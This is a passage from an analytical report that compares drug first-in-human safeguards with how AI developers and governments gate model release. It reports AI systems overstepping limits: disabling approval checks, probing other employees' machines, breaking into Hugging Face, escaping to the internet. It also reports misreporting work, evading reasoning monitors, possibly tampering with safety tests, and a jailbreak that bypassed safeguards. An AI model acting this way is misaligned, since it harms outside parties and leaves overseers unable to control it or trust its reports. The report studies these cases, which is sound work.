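| Repeated-dose toxicity in rats | Available for similar vaccines with the same fat particles |
| Where the vaccine goes in the body | Available for a cytomegalovirus vaccine |
| Damage to genes | Available for the new fat and a similar Zika vaccine |
| Human experience | About 365 people had received similar vaccines or a placebo |
| Immune response in ordinary mice | Early results |
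| Protection of animals from the virus | Missing |
| Whether the vaccine could make the disease worse | Missing |
| Study in pregnant rats | Missing; the trial excluded pregnant women |

The substitution was reasonable for toxicity. Moderna argued that the fat particles cause most of the toxicity in such vaccines and the particular RNA much less. Across the rat studies, the lowest dose that proved harmless was 89 micrograms. For a 300-gram rat, the FDA's body-surface-area conversion makes this equivalent to a human dose about 11 times the trial's highest (250 micrograms) and over 100 times its lowest (25 micrograms). This is only a rough check, because the conversion isn't meant for vaccines. One test for genetic damage in rats was weakly positive, but the result had no clear relation to dose. The protocol described the human risk as low because little of the vaccine travels through the body.

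Researchers couldn't use data from other vaccines to determine whether this one might make COVID-19 worse, since that depends on the immune response to the spike protein. There was reason to fear it might, because infants who received an experimental vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus in the 1960s became much sicker when they later caught the virus, and two died. Some experimental vaccines against SARS, a related coronavirus, had caused similar damage in animals. Researchers couldn't test for this in ordinary mice because the new virus barely infects them. Scientists had engineered susceptible mice after the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, but few laboratories had kept them, and breeders needed several more weeks to produce enough.

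Ethicists disagreed about going ahead. Kimmelman warned that emergencies create pressure to suspend normal standards, often unwisely. Bioethics Today's *Potential implications of testing an experimental mRNA-based vaccine during an emerging infectious* questioned taking even a minimal risk without preclinical proof of benefit. Mark Feinberg, who had helped develop an Ebola vaccine, thought there was no other way to get a vaccine in time. Arthur Caplan of New York University didn't consider parallel testing inherently unethical. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania asked how much time it would really save. She thought getting a vaccine in March 2021 instead of June was a much less certain gain than getting one within months.

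For the first trial, the test clearly favours going ahead. The initial plan was for 45 healthy adults aged 18 to 55. Even if waiting had offered a 10% chance of sparing all of them a serious injury, it would have averted only 4.5 expected injuries. If the vaccine had a one in ten chance of working, and a month's delay to a working vaccine would lead to 10,000 more deaths, then the expected toll of waiting a month would be 1,000 deaths. The risk to each volunteer was also below any sensible limit, because similar vaccines had caused no serious adverse events and volunteers could suffer enhanced disease only if they also caught the virus.

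The investigators also kept *H* small. According to NIAID, they first gave four volunteers 25 micrograms, then waited at least a day after the last of those doses before giving four more volunteers 100. They filled both groups only after all eight had passed the fifth day without triggering a halt. They could not give the highest dose until the whole 100-microgram group had passed the eighth day.

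The volunteers took the risk on poor terms. They could earn up to $1,100 for their visits. An American emergency law shielded the company and the investigators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Claims to a government fund had to be made within a year, and the fund covered only serious injury or death, and only costs that no other insurer would pay. The World Medical Association requires appropriate compensation and treatment for anyone harmed by taking part in research. It's doubtful that this fund met that standard, and a better fund would not have delayed the trial.

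*An mRNA Vaccine against SARS-CoV-2* reported that every volunteer in the first groups produced an immune response and that no safety problem required the trial to stop, although three people on the highest dose (21%) had severe reactions. The investigators never gave that dose to older volunteers. The mouse experiments on protection became public in June, and Moderna had results from monkeys by the time its phase 3 trial started on 27 July, so the missing evidence arrived before about 15,000 people received the vaccine. The vaccine prevented 94.1% of symptomatic cases in that trial. All 30 severe cases occurred in the placebo group, whereas enhanced disease would have made severe cases more common among vaccinated people.

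A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right, since a reckless trial can also end well, but the decision holds up on what people knew in March. Lynch's doubt about the value of a few months looks mistaken in hindsight, because the FDA authorised the vaccine in December 2020 and American deaths peaked the following month. DIA Global Forum's *The Next Public Health Emergency* asked whether vaccines 100 days sooner could have saved 2 million more lives. That would be 20,000 lives a day, more than the forecast peak of 15,000 daily deaths quoted in Moderna's filing, so it would require many uncounted deaths and a very fast supply of doses. Even 200,000 lives saved would far outweigh any plausible harm to the first volunteers.

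The vaccine's rare harms became apparent only after large numbers of people had received it. Neither the animal studies nor the first trial had revealed the risk of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) or of heart inflammation, which occurred mostly in young men.

### Deliberate infection

In a human challenge trial, investigators give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose. They can get an answer from a few dozen people in weeks, instead of waiting for some of 30,000 to catch the disease. The hazard is known, so the ethics depends on how well doctors can control it. Cholera is easy to treat, and in 2016 the FDA approved the vaccine Vaxchora largely because it had protected 90% of volunteers who drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination.

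In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed testing vaccines by deliberately exposing healthy young adults to the coronavirus, at a time when COVID-19 had no reliable treatment. They compared the participants' risk of death to that of donating a kidney, which society allows. Tens of thousands of people volunteered through a campaign called 1Day Sooner. Critics replied that the long-term effects of infection were still unknown, and that a vaccine that protected a 25-year-old might not protect the elderly, who needed it most.

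Britain began the first human challenge trial for COVID-19 in March 2021. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley et al., 2022) reported that 18 of the 34 volunteers analysed became infected. None became seriously ill, although most of those infected lost some of their sense of smell, and a few had not fully recovered it six months later. The trial taught scientists a good deal about early infection, but it came too late to speed up the first vaccines. Conventional trials had finished by the time the team had manufactured the virus under strict conditions and found a suitable dose. Advocates of challenge trials had a reasonable case on risk but underestimated how much preparation the trials would need.

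### Patients who can't wait

The FDA's expanded access programme lets patients who can't join a trial be treated with an experimental drug if their disease is serious, no comparable treatment exists, the possible benefit justifies the risk, and supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials. The company developing the drug must also agree. The required evidence grows with the number of patients. Preliminary data may be enough for a single dying patient, while a programme open to many usually needs results from late-stage trials.

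The FDA refuses very few requests for expanded access. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *Expanded Access of Investigational Drugs*, found that the agency's drug centre allowed 99.7% of almost 11,000 requests over ten years. They also found that bad reactions had led to a hold on only two of about a thousand development programmes, although companies often fear that a bad reaction in a very sick patient will set back their drug. The agency's review still has an effect. Its commissioner told Congress in 2017 that staff changed about one request in ten, for instance by adjusting the dose or adding monitoring.

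Campaigners still thought the process too slow, and in May 2018 President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act. It lets a patient with a life-threatening disease, who has exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial, obtain a drug without permission from the FDA or a full ethics board. A doctor must certify that the patient qualifies, and the patient must consent in writing. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, still be in active development, and not be under a clinical hold. Companies may refuse to supply the drug, and those that supply it have considerable protection from lawsuits.

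So even a law written to bypass the FDA keeps the gate on first human exposure. By the time a patient can get a drug under the law, other people have already taken it in a phase 1 trial, after the usual animal studies and thirty days of review. This is a fairly low standard for the patient, since phase 1 shows little about whether a drug works or about harm that builds up slowly.

Few people have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's annual summaries, which count drugs rather than patients, list only a handful a year, compared with more than a thousand expanded access requests. This suggests that the agency was seldom the obstacle. Companies decide whether to supply a drug through either route, and many have little of it to spare or don't want to bear the cost. Patients may also have to pay, because insurers rarely cover experimental treatment.

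A 2023 Montana law extended the idea to people who aren't terminally ill, and a second, in 2025, allowed the state to license clinics that offer experimental treatments. Both still require that a drug first complete phase 1.

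## How AI developers tie release to their own evaluations

AI developers have mostly set their own conditions for releasing a model, whereas the law sets the conditions for giving people a new drug. Developers publish their conditions in policies called frontier safety frameworks, which share a basic design. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to have certain safeguards in place before going further, and somebody at the company decides whether those safeguards are adequate.

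Under this design, a developer can still release a model after an alarming test result. A company usually abandons a drug that badly harms animals, because it can't remove the toxicity. But an AI developer whose model can break into computers can train it to refuse requests to do so, add filters that block those requests, and watch for misuse. The case for release then rests as much on tests of the safeguards as on tests of the model.

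### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

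OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management decides (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Management can also relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. Fortune (2025) reported that this exception could cover even a "critical risk" model. Until April 2025, OpenAI's policy ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

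The drug guideline M3(R2) specifies the number of species and the weeks of dosing, whereas OpenAI's framework lets the company decide what would show that a safeguard works. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but objected that it isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be about its safeguards.

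In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It appears not to have published the new version by early December, and in November it still rated its models High or Critical. But its practice had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now describes a gate on internal use as well as release, but in a blog post that it can change at any time. It wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

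### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to have a plainer rule. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model if it was well short of the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the company had put the next level of safeguards in place. If those safeguards weren't ready, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced a complete rewrite that dropped the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

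Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) sets out four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one models in a position to sabotage important work, and one models that can automate research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations call for a strong argument that the danger is contained, but Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

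Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. A drug company doesn't face this problem, because its rivals must do the same animal studies. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

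The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other circumstances, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause.

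These commitments therefore depend on what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI advances by two years' normal progress in one year and automated research is a likely cause. For example, if developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold a year, and the threshold would be a gain of roughly 81-fold in one year.

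Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't qualify if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic conceded that the threshold has been difficult to define. A gate is weaker when the company can redefine the threshold as its models approach it, even if each change is reasonable.

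Anthropic now publishes its main safety evidence in Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether the evidence is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, the board must also approve, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the board. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the company can decide without waiting for them.

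### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Google DeepMind had been reviewing safety cases before external launches of models that reached one of these levels. In September 2025, the framework's third edition extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach advanced levels in AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

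In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 update an improvement, partly because it requires better security against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the analysis called the new governance section "thin" and noted that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

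| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules described | Framework of April 2025 and practice of November 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Before staff use a model | Safety review | No published analysis; one is due within 30 days of identifying a much riskier model | Safety case for large-scale use, if the model reaches an advanced level in AI research |
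| Before outsiders use it | Safety review, with safeguards if the model reaches High | Published analysis when a significantly more capable model goes public | Safety case, if the model reaches a set capability level |
| Who decides | Management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| What may let the company go ahead anyway | A rival's release, if overall risk doesn't rise | The lack of a significant lead, or benefits that it thinks justify the risk | Its own judgment, possibly including what rivals do |

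None of the three has published a rule requiring a particular study before partners can receive a model. OpenAI's review for external deployment appears to cover partners too. Anthropic's policy refers to models it "publicly" deploys, which may exclude models it gives only to selected organisations.

### Staff as the first people exposed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers when outsiders had finished testing their models (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). One company answered that all outside tests for hacking ability, hidden scheming and awareness of being tested came before broad internal use. Another answered that the outside tests finished after its staff had begun using the model widely.

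Staff often give a model more freedom than customers do. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, noted that employees may connect models to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that pursues hidden goals, to automate its AI research.

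In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had paused the internal deployment of a model after it took actions that its users had not authorised. The company built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second copy of OpenAI's coding program with the approval checks switched off in order to use a project-management tool, though it didn't need to. In another, after a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to get into. OpenAI then let its staff use the model again.

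This resembles a clinical hold on a drug trial, except that OpenAI imposed the hold, answered the objections and decided whether the answer was good enough. The replay was also a limited test because it used situations the company already knew about, and a monitor can do well on those and still miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

Internal use can also damage the evidence for later decisions, because an AI model, unlike a drug, could tamper with its own safety tests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, discusses the possibility that a model working as a researcher could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead staff about an experiment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that documentation by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that such changes might look like ordinary work. If reviewers missed them, the changes could weaken the safety measures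 for future models.

A model can harm outsiders even before any employee uses it for practical work. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was running a test meant to precede human exposure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

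OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation of its research systems, but on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet. IT之家 reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and tests its isolated systems by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of them.

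### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, stated that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The results behind this conclusion were a few days old, and Astra was still in development.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), these included isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The company also promised that government agencies and independent organisations would test Astra's hacking ability before deployment.

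On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Astra finding and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. Many Astra and cybersecurity projects also remained on hold. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the work would stay halted until the requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

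On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access "over the coming days" to all paying ChatGPT users and to developers who build on OpenAI's models.

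OpenAI's evidence for the release was mostly about safeguards and behaviour. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in tests where the task was very hard or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. (The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, a summary of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, gave 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol in what seems to be a similar test.) When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards mattered because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes outside tests of its alignment by Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute.

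The written threshold led OpenAI to disclose a dangerous result within a day and stop valuable work for weeks. But the company developed the stricter requirements when it already had the model, then judged for itself that it had met them. Its framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, and outsiders had little chance to examine that specification before the release. The first customers had Astra two days after OpenAI classed it as Critical, whereas the FDA has 30 days to review an IND before anyone takes the drug.

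Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also flag ordinary users' legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt it, even in work unrelated to security.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the problems were "staying within scope and authorization" and how the model described its work to users.

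Neither problem belongs to the three capabilities for which OpenAI's framework sets thresholds. The company chose to stop this release while it was competing hard with Anthropic and raising money, which is evidence that a developer can hold back a product unilaterally. But OpenAI explained the decision in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, and it is hard to learn much from the case.

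OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving it, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to the documentation that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6.1 on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

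The first of these results is awkward, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for communicating poorly with users. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the shelved model, since OpenAI compared it with the original instead. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It is strange to make public release the main gate for this capability, because a model can most easily speed up or corrupt AI research inside the company that built it.

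### Trusted partners and first cohorts

The best-known case of trusted-partner access is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to about a dozen named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It called the programme Project Glasswing and had no plans to release the model generally.

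None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns hacking. The company chose to restrict the model without a written rule requiring it, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said it wanted better safeguards before offering models of this ability to everyone, but it didn't publish a test for those safeguards to pass. Its later public models included the Fable line, and by November Fable 5.2 was about level with GPT-6.2 Astra on a general capability index, according to thezvi.

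Like the small first cohort of a drug trial, partner access gives the product to a few people while the developer watches what happens. Unlike that cohort, which gets the lowest dose, trusted partners usually receive the strongest version, with fewer restrictions than the public will ever get. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Ordinary customers got a version that refused such requests.

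Investigators choose volunteers whose reactions they can observe and treat, whereas AI developers choose partners whom they trust and who have systems to defend. These partners can report bugs and misuse, but a good record among careful security teams shows little about what criminals would do with the same model. Early access gives defenders a useful head start, but it does not show that wider release would be safe.

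For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI limits partners to an approved field and use, monitors them, and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. It also reduced the number of people with the freest access, so partner access can shrink as well as grow when a new model raises the risk. At launch, only a smaller group, separately approved by OpenAI under the name Daybreak Red, was due to get a version with fewer refusals on cybersecurity.

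The conditions for expanding access are much less clear. A European drug trial must state in advance how far the dose may rise and which reactions will stop it. OpenAI has described the order in which groups will get access to Astra, but not the results that would trigger each step. On 1 September the company told Axios that a broadly available version was coming soon and declined to be more specific. Two days later, it planned to move from selected organisations to all paying users within days, which left little time to learn from the first group.

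### Testing cut short

Developers had a poor record of finishing tests on time in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to test newer OpenAI models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had allowed "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

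Other models were released without a safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the early version experimental, and published its first report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. Without a report, outsiders can't check whether a company ran its safety tests, though it may have done so.

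Anthropic met its commitments partly by changing them. On 14 May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its next level of safeguards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under those safeguards. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that such theft hardly affected the main danger, misuse by large numbers of customers. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when it first applied.

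The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded the companies twice in 2025. Between July and December, Anthropic stayed at a C+, OpenAI rose from a C to a C+, and Google DeepMind rose from a C− to a C. No company scored above a D in either edition for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so a company might dispute the grading scale, but the ranking reflects published policies and the companies' own answers.

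By late 2026 OpenAI was publishing its safety reports on the day of release. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared with the model on 17 November and has a public log of later changes. Outside testers still worked to a tight schedule. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October, reported first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

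Those 18 days were enough to find a fault in an early version of the model. With the outer filters switched off, it rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Even without that fix, the production safeguards would probably have given some protection, because the versions with all of them in place refused these requests throughout. But if the filters had failed, the early version itself would have provided little protection.

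## Government review of AI models before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide for themselves whether their safety evidence is good enough to release a model. Governments increasingly want to see that evidence, but few can stop a release because of it. China's rules were the only main ones in force in December 2026 that required developers to pass specified tests and complete an official filing before the public could use a model. The European Union requires a risk report before launch, but not approval. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. In June 2026, however, the US government used export law against a model three days after its release, and the developer withdrew it from all customers.

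| Rules | What is due before release | What the authorities can stop |
|---|---|---|
| US federal testing | Nothing; developers may offer access | Nothing |
| California and New York laws | A published safety policy and a report on the new model | Nothing directly; the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | A risk assessment and, under the EU's code of practice, a report to the AI Office | Continued supply of a model already on the market |
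| US export controls | Nothing, unless the government has issued an order | Access by foreign nationals |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Safety tests and an official filing | The public launch |

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to do the same. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards so that testers can find out what the model itself can do, for example in planning a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack.

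CAISI can't demand a model or delay its release. If the centre told a developer that its model was dangerous, the developer could still legally release it the next day. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and it has fewer than 200 staff. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, put its budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically.

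The centre is also subject to political pressure. The White House forced out the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Next Web attributed his removal to his connection with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models.

### The June 2026 order

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, and compared it to the FDA's review of drugs. The president's chief of staff later played down the idea, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Trump then called off signing an early version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework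 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, offers developers a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask the government whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, decides this using a classified test. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

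The review would therefore come before trusted-partner access, which is earlier than most proposed AI gates. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government only two. The order concerns only hacking ability and doesn't specify a test result that would prevent a model's release. It also rules out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The FDA also has 30 days to review an IND, but it can stop the trial from starting by imposing a clinical hold.

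Officials finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cybersecurity assessments that are voluntary for companies. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

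On 10 September the framework was still secret. CBS News reported that companies didn't have to publish review results or even say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". By then the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government still hadn't published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

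Some of the tests are worth keeping secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on known questions, and the questions might help attackers. But the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests for, its deadlines and the consequences of a bad result without revealing the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't take developers' money, assess the models first. It also recommended public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

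In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the testing centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

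The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate agreement, doesn't create a gate either. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page accord on 29 September. They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These deadlines aren't tied to the release of a model.

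### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own teams, the American and British governments and several private organisations had together already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

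On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. American export law can treat giving sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

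The government's concern was a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Officials said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. The letter didn't explain the concern, and Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence".

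Anthropic then examined what it believed was the report behind the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

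Most of the public evidence on this point comes from Anthropic, which was losing business every day the models were off, but the government never published an assessment that contradicted that evidence. Sexton noted that Amazon had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, so the people who decided to act may not have known what the testers had found.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July, after about 18 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards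 and found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to any future model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would also provide staff to help with the tests and computing power to run them. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed some of the company's pledges in the letter that ended the controls.

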